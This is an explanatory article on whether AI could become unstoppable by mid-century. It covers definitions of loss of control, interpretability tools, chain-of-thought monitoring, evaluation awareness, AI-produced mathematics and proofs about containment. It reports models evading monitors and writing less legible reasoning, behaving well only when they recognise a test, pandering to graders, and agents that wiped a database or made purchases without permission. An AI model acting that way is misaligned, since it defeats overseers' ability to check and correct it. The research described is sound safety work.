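# Could AI become unstoppable by mid-century?

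## What does it mean to say that AI could become unstoppable?

In the literature on artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means a hypothetical state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop one or more AI systems and have no clear way to regain that power. The claim that AI could become unstoppable by mid-century is a strong version of this idea, in which machine learning passes beyond human understanding and control by about 2050 and people cannot regain the decision-making power they have lost. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts, found that researchers disagree widely on the subject. Some think an outcome as extreme as human extinction is plausible. Others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

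Some of the disagreement arises because the claim packs several statements into one. Four of them can be true or false separately, and the date makes a fifth:

1. AI surpasses people at most intellectual work.
2. People no longer understand how AI systems reach their results.
3. People no longer make the important decisions.
4. People cannot reverse the change.
5. All of this happens by about 2050.

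AI could outperform people without taking control from them. Chess programs have been stronger than every human player for years, and people have not lost control of chess as a result. People also often keep control of things they understand poorly. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. The part about decisions concerns whether a minister or a manager still weighs the options or merely signs what a system proposes.

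A loss of control over AI would make it unstoppable only if people could not reverse the loss, whatever they gave up. If they could regain control by shutting half the world's data centres, the loss would still be a disaster, but AI would not be unstoppable. The point of no return is the moment after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and people might pass it without noticing. Some writers instead apply the word to AI research, as the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber did in 2023 when he called progress in AI unstoppable. That claim is about laboratories and the competition between them, and it could be true even if every AI system had a working off switch.

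### Trained models and agents

The worry about understanding starts with how developers make these systems. A programmer who writes tax software writes a rule for each income band, so anyone puzzled by a result can look up the line that produced it. A machine-learning model has no such lines, because developers instead set up a network of simple calculating units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. They feed it examples, and whenever the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first stage of training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. In a second stage, developers reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they do not.

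Whatever rules the model learns are stored as numbers in its weights, so developers can know every detail of the training procedure and still not know what the model will do in a new situation. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a system to collect a coin in a simple game. During training, the coin was always in the same spot. When the researchers moved it, the system ignored the coin and went to the old spot. Training had rewarded "get the coin" and "go to that spot" equally, and nobody had chosen between the two rules.

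A model that only answers questions produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. To build an AI agent, developers connect a model to software that gives it tools, such as a memory, a web browser or a command line (a window in which typed commands operate a computer). The user states a goal. The model produces a first step, the software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or fails. Most writing about loss of control is about agents because their mistakes can directly delete a file or make a payment.

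### Competing definitions

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". An unstoppable AI is the second case, where regaining control is impossible. The 2025 edition of their report used the looser phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which covered both cases. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency response scheme on the distinction between them.

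The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a less demanding definition of loss of control, which Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) quote in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*: risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The loss does not have to be permanent, or even expensive to repair. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines loss of control as a situation in which the operator can no longer prevent or contain unwanted outcomes or return the system to an earlier safe state. The institute also sets out warning levels from 0 to 5. Even at level 5, where corrective measures fail and harm is widespread, a few options for containment may remain.

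None of these definitions requires superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual field, but some others do. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared definitions of loss of control for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. They found that some writers expect loss of control once AI is more intelligent than people, while others refer explicitly to superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell assumes only a "sufficiently capable machine".

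These differences determine what counts as evidence. In 2025 a coding system wiped a live database after being explicitly told to change nothing. On the broadest reading of the European definition, that was already a loss of control, since the user could not reliably direct the system. It was not one under the definition of Bengio and colleagues, because people regained control easily. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) requires only that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, which is an even easier test to meet. One person can therefore report that loss of control has happened, another can call it speculative, and both can be right about the same facts. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date".

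Most of the definitions also leave "control" itself undefined. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) discusses this gap and adds that enough disruption can cause people to lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, if a series of automated failures left a country's payment system unmanageable, neither people nor any AI would control it.

### Degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues tried to get past disagreements over wording by sorting the cases that people describe. They read 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They plotted those 12 by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and used the plot to define three categories.

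Stix and colleagues use "deviation" for an event that causes some harm or inconvenience but that people can contain easily. For example, a user asked OpenAI's agent Operator only to find the cheapest option for a purchase, and the agent bought the item without asking. The wiped database is another example. They would not call either event a loss of control. They set the threshold for that at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure they took from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks and adjusted for inflation.

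Bounded loss of control means great damage that people can contain, though perhaps with great losses. Eight of the 12 scenarios fit this definition. In the one closest to ordinary life, an AI system locks administrators out of the computers that run critical services, and work at hospitals and ports slows drastically. Engineers eventually take the systems offline, but recovery is slow.

Strict loss of control is harm of the greatest severity that no later action can repair. The remaining four scenarios fall in this category, and all four end in human extinction. There is no everyday example of such harm, but it is comparable to the extinction of another species, which no effort or expense can reverse.

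"Strict" and "unstoppable" have different meanings. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for persistence as for severity, a shortcut they acknowledge, so their chart cannot show an outcome that does little measurable damage but lasts forever. They also left human disempowerment out of the study as too uncertain. Yet a world in which people are safe and well fed, but can never again overrule the systems that run it, would be permanent without being a catastrophe in dollar terms. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* does allow for such cases. It describes outcomes where regaining control is impossible as ranging from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity, and does not require extinction.

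### The sudden route and the gradual route

AI could become unstoppable in two quite different ways. In the sudden one, an AI system acts against the people who oversee it, for instance by hiding what it does, copying itself to other computers or preventing its own shutdown. Bengio and colleagues call this active loss of control and list three conditions for it. The system must be capable of undermining control, it must tend to use that capability, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity to do so. A customer-service chatbot with no access to other computers does not meet the last condition, however clever it is.

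In the gradual scenario, no AI system resists human control. Companies and governments hand decisions to AI systems because the systems do well, people trust them, and competitors have already done the same. Bengio and colleagues call this "passive loss of control", and some researchers describe the long-run result as "gradual disempowerment".

Barrett and colleagues rightly treat speed separately from resistance, because loss of control can be slow with resistance or fast without it. A deceptive system might gather influence over many years, while a government at war might hand its targeting decisions to software within weeks, without any deception. The Institute for Security and Technology expects loss of control to emerge gradually, whatever the mechanism.

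The sudden and gradual routes call for different remedies. An off switch deals with the sudden route if it works. On the gradual route, the switch may work, but by then hospitals, banks and armies depend on the systems it would turn off. One of the harder questions in the debate is whether the harm from shutting those systems down could ever be more than people could bear, or would only be severe.

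### Early statements of the idea

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a BBC radio talk of 1951, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed to start with a fairly simple machine and educate it. A schoolmaster would teach it using two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain, much as developers now reward and penalise a model's outputs. The schoolmaster would have no detailed knowledge of the machine's inner workings, so that nobody could build in the right answers and call it learning. Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip people before long, because they would not die and could improve by talking to one another. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. He gave no date and did not discuss whether people could take control back.

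Norbert Wiener, the American founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), came closer to the question of reversal. He warned in 1950 that a machine able to learn would not necessarily decide as people would. In a 1960 article in *Science*, he argued that if a machine acts irrevocably, and so fast that people have the facts they need only after it has finished, they had better be sure beforehand that the purpose they gave it is the one they want. The argument applies to any machine that is faster than its supervisors, even if it is no more intelligent.

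The mid-century date has a precedent in *March of the Machines* (1997), by the British cybernetics professor Kevin Warwick. Warwick thought machines would almost inevitably take over once they became more intelligent than people. He expected economic incentives to drive automation and arms races to make military robots increasingly autonomous. According to the blurb of the 1997 edition, robots would have the brain power of cats within five years, and robots more intelligent than humans were "ten to 50 years" away, or between 2007 and 2047. The 2007 to 2047 range is for superior intelligence, though, and doesn't give a date for the takeover.

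### Accepting one part and rejecting another

Warwick's reviewers were already disputing different parts of the claim. John Durant, in the *New Statesman*, objected that computers are expressions of human power: "we use the machines; they don't use us." He was denying that people will stop making the decisions, and a person can agree with him while expecting machines to outdo people at every intellectual task. V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva, in the journal *Human Physiology*, doubted that machines would become superior at all. They added that if some machines did rebel, people could turn other machines against them. This second argument is about reversal, and it could hold even if they were wrong about superiority.

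Other combinations of views are just as coherent. An engineer may grant that nobody can trace a large model's answer through its weights, yet see little danger in that. A civil servant may think current AI mediocre and still fear that ministries will rely on it until no one remembers how to do the work. Someone else may accept all four parts but expect AI to become unstoppable in 2150 rather than by mid-century.

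The division also helps explain why informed people give such different probabilities. Suppose someone takes the five parts in order and estimates how likely each is, given that the earlier ones hold. The probability that all five hold is the product of those estimates. It is about 33 per cent if each estimate is 80 per cent, about 3 per cent if each is 50 per cent, and about 0.03 per cent if each is 20 per cent. The highest result is about a thousand times the lowest, even though no part was judged certain or impossible.

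But that product is the probability of the full claim only. People might permanently lose control of the important decisions by 2050 to systems that are not superior to them, or that they understand quite well, and every such path adds to the probability of an irreversible loss. A sceptic about superintelligence therefore has a good reason to give the full claim a low probability, but needs a separate argument to give loss of control an equally low one.

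## How well do people understand what AI systems do?

When people say that nobody understands modern AI, they may mean that nobody can predict what a system will do, that nobody can explain the computation behind its output, or that nobody can check whether the output is right. A person can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a program that splits whole numbers into prime factors returns 83 and 97 when given 8,051. Anyone can check this by multiplying, without knowing how the program found them. The programmer can explain every step of the method but could not have predicted the two factors without doing the calculation. A user who has seen the program stall on every very long number can predict that it will stall on the next one, without being able to explain why.

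People can partly predict, explain and check what large AI models do. Developers predict a model's behaviour mainly by testing it. They explain that behaviour by studying the model's internal computation or reading the reasoning it writes down, and they check its output wherever someone can tell whether it is correct.

### Looking inside a model

A language model breaks its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Each list passes through many layers that change it, and the model uses the final version to compute how likely each possible next token is. Concepts correspond to patterns across many numbers, and a single number rarely means anything by itself. Researchers call these patterns features in interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computation produces its outputs.

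To find features, researchers run many texts through the model and record the lists of numbers it produces internally. They then train a second, simpler network to rebuild each list as a sum of a few patterns drawn from a large stock, and look at which texts make a given pattern strong. If a pattern is strong whenever the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge, they label it "Golden Gate Bridge". This label is a guess, because the pattern might track San Francisco, or suspension bridges in general. To test the guess, they strengthen the pattern, delete it or swap it for another while the model is running, and see whether the output changes as the label implies.

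In March 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published two papers that linked features into chains. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues set out the method in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered Austin, and they found features for Texas in the chain between question and answer. When they replaced those with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. In another experiment the model wrote rhyming couplets. Features for a possible rhyme word were active before the model began the second line, and when the researchers suppressed them, it wrote a line with a different ending.

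A model's explanation of its own reasoning can be fluent but wrong. In the arithmetic example, the model added 36 and 59 by running two calculations in parallel, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, it described carrying the one, as children are taught to do.

Lindsey and colleagues said that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method analyses a simplified stand-in for the model, which gave the same output as the real one in only about half of cases. They added correction terms to account for the difference, but could not interpret those terms. A person needed several hours to make sense of the result, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

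Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, started from a different question: which words does an internal state make the model likelier to say, now or later? For each layer, they measured how a small change in the list of numbers at one position alters the final list at that position and at every later one. They averaged the result over positions and over a thousand prompts:

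$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the list at the last layer and position $t'$, which is either $t$ or later, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. If researchers multiply any list by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's usual last step, they get a ranking of words. Averaging picks out the words that the list tends to make the model say, whatever the sentence. Mathematicians call a table of such rates of change a Jacobian, so the paper calls the tool the Jacobian lens.

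In one demonstration, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model output only the count, but the lens gave "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the instruction nor the output, along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". When the researchers suppressed the patterns that the lens picks out, the model still wrote fluently and parsed its input, but it did poorly on more complex reasoning. They also tried the lens on two models trained to behave badly. For one that pandered to biases in its grading system, the lens gave "reward" and "bias". For one disposed to write malicious code, it gave "secretly" and "trick". *J-Space*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an openly available model, so the technique can work on models other than Claude.

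The lens still misses a lot. It can identify only concepts that fit into one token, its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues think it captures the underlying structure only approximately. Most of the model's features also lie outside the patterns it detects. Nobody has a good figure for the share of a model's behaviour that people can now explain. The "quarter of prompts" from 2025 doesn't measure that share, because the researchers chose the prompts and kept them short.

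### Reading the chain of thought

In daily practice, developers use a much easier method. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this chain of thought, or have another model read it, to look for signs of a harmful plan. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its model GPT-6 Astra, lists such monitoring among the company's precautions during development.

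A model's written reasoning is informative because the model can do only a limited amount of computation per token. On a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person does long division on paper. In July 2025 Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several competing companies and research institutes argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this gives overseers a rare opportunity to monitor models. When Astra came out, Gizmodo recalled that the paper had called the opportunity "fragile" and that several OpenAI researchers had co-written it. If developers reward only correct final answers, the reasoning may drift away from ordinary language. If they penalise suspicious thoughts, the model may learn to leave those out of the text and act on them anyway. New designs might also do more of the reasoning in internal numbers that nobody can read.

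The early evidence was fairly reassuring. OpenAI built a test called CoT-Control and found that reasoning models struggled to control their own chains of thought, which should make it hard for them to hide anything there. But Forkast, a trade news site, reports that the controllability score rose from 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 per cent for its successor, Astra. Forkast describes this as an improvement, though it is bad news for anyone who relies on reading the chain of thought. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can work from the chain of thought.

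OpenAI's overview adds that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it can sometimes get past the company's monitors when testers push it to. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking text. It infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the comparison with long division, since a model that can do a task in its head leaves no working for the monitor to read. Forkast attributes the less legible reasoning to recurrent depth, a design that passes a model's internal state through the same layers repeatedly. That would be the kind of change Korbak and colleagues feared, though OpenAI's overview does not mention it.

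The evasion results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, but the company considers Astra better behaved than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. To the extent that monitors catch misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, though, a model that writes down less of its reasoning will receive fewer flags for the same conduct. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought, and the Jacobian lens is one candidate.

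### Models that recognise a test

Developers test a model before release and assume that it will behave similarly afterwards. This assumption may be wrong if the model can tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell evaluations from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model at the time, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same year, reports that the model said, unprompted, that it suspected it was being tested in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from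 an automated audit.

The second figure is probably too low as a measure of recognition, because a model can register that a situation is artificial without mentioning it. In some safety tests, Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens gave words like "fake" and "fictional" even though the model had not written that the situation was artificial. When they deleted the patterns corresponding to those words, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways it had not before. At least part of its good behaviour in those tests therefore depended on treating the situation as unreal. But deleting patterns can also push a model into a state it would never reach in ordinary use, so the experiment does not show how often the model would misbehave after release.

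Both published rates come from 2025 models that their developers have since replaced, so they are a weak guide to newer ones. Testers can respond by making their tests more realistic, for instance by building them from real work, as OpenAI did with its coding tasks. The tests need only be realistic enough that a model cannot tell whether a situation is real, because then it cannot behave well only in the tests.

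### Proofs that no person has followed

Checking looks like the most promising of the three abilities, since a person may be able to confirm an answer without knowing where it came from. Mathematics is the clearest test of how much people can check. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, mostly the work of an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems with claimed results out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had posed to the model. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

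About 42 per cent of the main results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A person or machine writes the theorem and every step of the proof in Lean, and a program then checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check is the same for both and requires no understanding of the subject, so a theorem can pass even if no person has ever followed the argument.

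The other manuscripts had no such protection, and errors soon turned up. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error, which had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 more, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to an outdated citation. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in frontier mathematics. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about those without a Lean check.

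Human understanding is further behind. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a leading Lean user, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven that seemed relevant to him, only one of which had a Lean check. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Others were more welcoming. The Harvard mathematician Michael Douglas spoke of "a new era", and Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, thought the papers he had looked at cited other people's work better than before.

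Even with Lean proofs, somebody has to translate between ordinary mathematical language and code, and when an AI system does this, the code may prove something other than what the paper argues. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They wrote a faulty proof of the true statement that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least $-1$. Their proof factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x+1)(x-1)^2$. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to turn this argument into Lean, it produced a valid proof with the correct factors, so the code passed the check even though the original argument was wrong.

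Bastounis and colleagues found similar gaps in OpenAI's most famous result. In September 2026 the company announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. In one lemma, the paper controls a quantity using four additional derivatives of a function, while the Lean code needs five and therefore proves a weaker estimate. Elsewhere the code reaches a different bound by a different argument. The three researchers take no position on whether the written proof is correct, but they argue that no algorithm can guarantee faithful translation in general. One of them, Anders Hansen, believes that the Lean code does represent a solution,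 and OpenAI concedes that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. If so, mathematicians who study the paper are reading a proof that no machine has checked.

Even a theorem translated faithfully into Lean may not be the one people wanted. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework that underlies particle physics. This is part of another famous prize problem. A committee of physicists initially held back the 1,147-page manuscript, then released it in November. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics blog, argues that the weak kind of existence the model proved doesn't count under the official problem description unless the solver also establishes further properties. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*,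 a later post on the same blog, complains that the committee's assessments mainly check that the Lean code matches the claims in words. The blogger is a fierce critic of the company and may be too harsh, but Lean cannot settle a dispute about what the theorem means and whether it matters.

In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) gives a practical reason to care about understanding. He expects mathematicians to find all sorts of new uses for the ideas in these papers once they grasp them. Alternatively, he says, the understanding and the applications could be left to AI models as well. Mathematics is the easy case because its rules of proof are exact enough for software such as Lean to apply, and no equivalent software exists for checking whether a hospital should adopt a new triage policy.

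### Does control require understanding?

People can sometimes control what they do not understand, as the history of aspirin shows. Anaesthetists control drugs whose workings scientists still argue about, because they know from long experience what each dose does, they watch the patient throughout, and they can stop the drug. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, without first finding out why.

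An anaesthetic, though, behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching, whereas markets consist of people who anticipate what regulators will do. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned that a statistical pattern may collapse once a government tries to exploit it, because people respond to the new policy. Governments still regulate markets, but less reliably than anaesthetists put people to sleep.

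Ordinary software has also been built to recognize tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. The cars passed their official tests for years, but on the road some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the discrepancy by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads, without needing to understand the software.

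An AI agent might be harder to catch than Volkswagen's software for two reasons. First, the software could not adapt when the researchers changed the test, but an AI system that can model its overseers might adjust to a new check without having been programmed to. Second, the exhaust sensors were outside the car's control, whereas much of the evidence about an AI system, including its chain of thought, is text that the system produces. The results so far show only part of this behaviour. Astra evaded monitors largely when testers instructed it to, and Claude's good behaviour in some tests depended on recognising that it was being tested. Neither experiment showed a model that kept adapting to its overseers on its own initiative.

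Some researchers accept that they may never understand a powerful model and try to control it anyway. Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues assumed in *AI Control* (2023) that a strong model might be working against its users. They had a weaker but more trustworthy model read the strong model's code, and people inspected the most suspicious samples. This approach doesn't require understanding what happens inside the strong model, but it needs someone who can recognise a bad output. It should work for ordinary software, but would be much less dependable for work like the October manuscripts, where experts could not follow some of the arguments.

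People can remain in control of an AI system without being able to explain how it works. The lack of explanation becomes dangerous when they can neither trust their tests nor judge the results, because they then have no other way to check the system. In that situation, a reliable internal sign that a model is deceiving its users would be enough, even if most of its computation remained unexplained.

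Gurnee and colleagues offer some evidence that such partial knowledge can be useful. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and the improvement largely disappeared when they removed the patterns the training had created. But the experiment also means that training can change what the lens shows. Developers who trained a model until its lens readings looked harmless might no longer be able to rely on the lens for warnings, just as penalising suspicious thoughts can make the chain of thought unreliable.

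## Can it be proved that a superior AI cannot be controlled?

Some computer scientists have tried to settle the question of control by proof instead of by testing models. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no program could reliably tell whether a superintelligent AI will harm people. The argument rests on a theorem Turing proved in 1936.

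### From the halting problem to harm

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to write a single program that can determine, in finite time, whether any given program will stop on any given input. Turing proved that no such program can exist.

Suppose somebody had written a program, Halt, that correctly determines whether any program stops on a given input. A programmer could then write another program, Contrary, that takes the code of any program and uses Halt to check whether that program stops when given its own code as input. Contrary loops forever if Halt returns "stops", and stops if Halt returns "runs forever". If the programmer runs Contrary on its own code, whatever Halt returns about Contrary is wrong, so Halt cannot exist.

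Alfonseca and colleagues apply this result to harm. They suppose that someone has written Harm(R, D), which returns "true" if running program R on input D harms people and "false" if it does not. They then construct a program called HaltHarm(T, I), which has two steps:

1. Run program T on input I, cut off from the outside world.
2. Run a routine that harms people.

Step 1 cannot hurt anyone, and HaltHarm reaches step 2 only if T stops. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T stops. Anyone who had Harm could apply it to HaltHarm and learn whether T stops, for any T and any I. That would solve the halting problem, so nobody can write Harm either.

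Alfonseca and colleagues extend this result to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could simulate any program, and that its input, the state of the world, is arbitrarily complex. They call the machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would need Harm, so they conclude that none works in every case. Their definition of containment is demanding. Locking the machine in a vault forever would prevent the harm, but it would not meet the definition because it would block harmless actions too.

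*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), an earlier version of the paper, called containment impossible. The published version instead refers to "total containment", and allows that approximate checks might bring the error rate arbitrarily close to zero, though never to zero. A low error rate is less reassuring when there are many attempts. If a checker misses one harmful program in a million, and an AI system submits a million harmful programs, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63 per cent, assuming the errors are independent.

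### All programs or one program

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge replied within two months. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) objects that the theorem is about a procedure that works for every possible program, whereas engineers want to know about the one they have built. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement.

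One of the examples Alfonseca and colleagues chose has since shown that individual cases can be settled even when the general problem is unsolvable. A busy beaver is a very simple machine that writes as many symbols as any machine of its size can before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers, and in 2021 they noted that about 40 machines with five states were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all of them and confirmed that the record holder from 1989 was the five-state busy beaver.

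Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection, so they assumed that a superintelligence could run any program. They reason that checking such a system would mean checking every program. CSER replies that being able to run any program does not mean running arbitrary ones. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but people have reasons for what they choose to calculate. Developers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary subroutines.

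Restricting an AI to a fixed set of verified routines would make it much less useful. A coding agent, for example, could not do its job, which is to write and run new programs. CSER also grants that complex programs can have consequences nobody foresees in practice, even if there is no proof that foreseeing them is impossible.

### Simple programs are just as hard

The proof does not depend on intelligence. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example program that a beginner could write. It goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards, and if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes, it opens a safe that it must never open. The program is harmless exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but they have not proved the conjecture.

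The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that superintelligence is any less controllable than a spreadsheet macro. People have used unverified software for decades, mostly without disaster, and Pérez-Acle's simulations help explain why. He generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, a test that ran each one for 8 steps missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe ones. A 128-step test missed no unsafe programs of any length.

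But random programs are not designed to pass a test. Pérez-Acle concludes that the hard cases come from programs written to defeat the checker, and a capable AI system might be good at writing them. The proof does not depend on the AI's intelligence, but that intelligence could affect how often the hard cases occur. Anyone who is reassured by ordinary software is assuming that the AI will not look for gaps in its checks, and that assumption needs evidence.

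### Rejecting whatever lacks a proof

Iyad Rahwan, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, says in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that people might never know whether a containment program was still analysing a threat or had stopped to contain the AI, which would make the program "unusable". A simple way to limit the wait is to set a deadline and reject every program that the checker has not cleared by then.

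The Linux operating system already includes a checker like this. It lets small programs extend the core of the system only if it can prove them safe. The checker also rejects some harmless programs, so it doesn't contradict the theorem.

Pérez-Acle measured this loss on tiny model programs, using a crude rule that rejects any program containing the forbidden operation. The rule accepted 71.9 per cent of the safe programs with three states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. A better rule would accept more, but no sound rule can accept every safe program. He proves this with a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A sound checker can never certify this program, so the program never performs the operation and is harmless. It is only slightly longer than the checker. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety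 Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, reaches the related result that any fixed sound verifier has a level of complexity above which it cannot certify even behaviour that complies with the rules. The safe programs rejected would therefore include many complicated ones, which are much of what people want from advanced AI.

Developers could shift some of the burden to an AI system by requiring it to submit a proof of safety with each program, as OpenAI's model supplied Lean proofs with some of its theorems. Somebody would still have to define harm in code, though. A checker can recognise the opening of a safe because it is a single operation, but nobody has a formal definition of harming people, which seems a bigger practical obstacle than the halting problem.

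### Limits on time and memory

Turing's theorem assumes unlimited time and memory, and real computers have neither. A program with finite memory must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, so in principle people can always find out what it will do. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of calculation per input and always stops. If the input has $L$ bits, a tester could try all $2^L$ inputs, but this is impractical even for short texts. An input of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters, would require roughly 10³⁰¹ tests, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰).

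Limiting how long a program can run does not guarantee that it can be checked quickly. Pérez-Acle adapts Turing's trick by writing a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. If the checker finishes early, the program still has time to do this, so a checker that is always right must spend about the whole time limit on some programs. He wrote such a program against each of eight checkers, and only the one that simulated the full run was right. In the worst case, checking a program in advance therefore takes about as long as running it in a sealed test environment. A sealed environment also may not be realistic enough to reveal what a program that trades shares or negotiates contracts would do outside.

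Melo and colleagues prefer to filter a model's output. A judging program examines each output before release and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. This makes the system slower and somewhat less accurate, and the judging program again needs a definition of harm. Agents make the problem harder. A preprint of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), notes that an agent built on a model that always stops may itself never stop, because it runs the model in a loop. Capping the number of steps guarantees that the agent stops but rules out long tasks.

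Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that this works only for one fixed system at one moment. If the system can rewrite itself, no general method can determine whether the next version will still be safe. The objection applies to a system that changes itself freely. Developers can avoid the problem by freezing a model and checking every new version separately, but the model then cannot learn between checks.

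### Ashby's law of requisite variety

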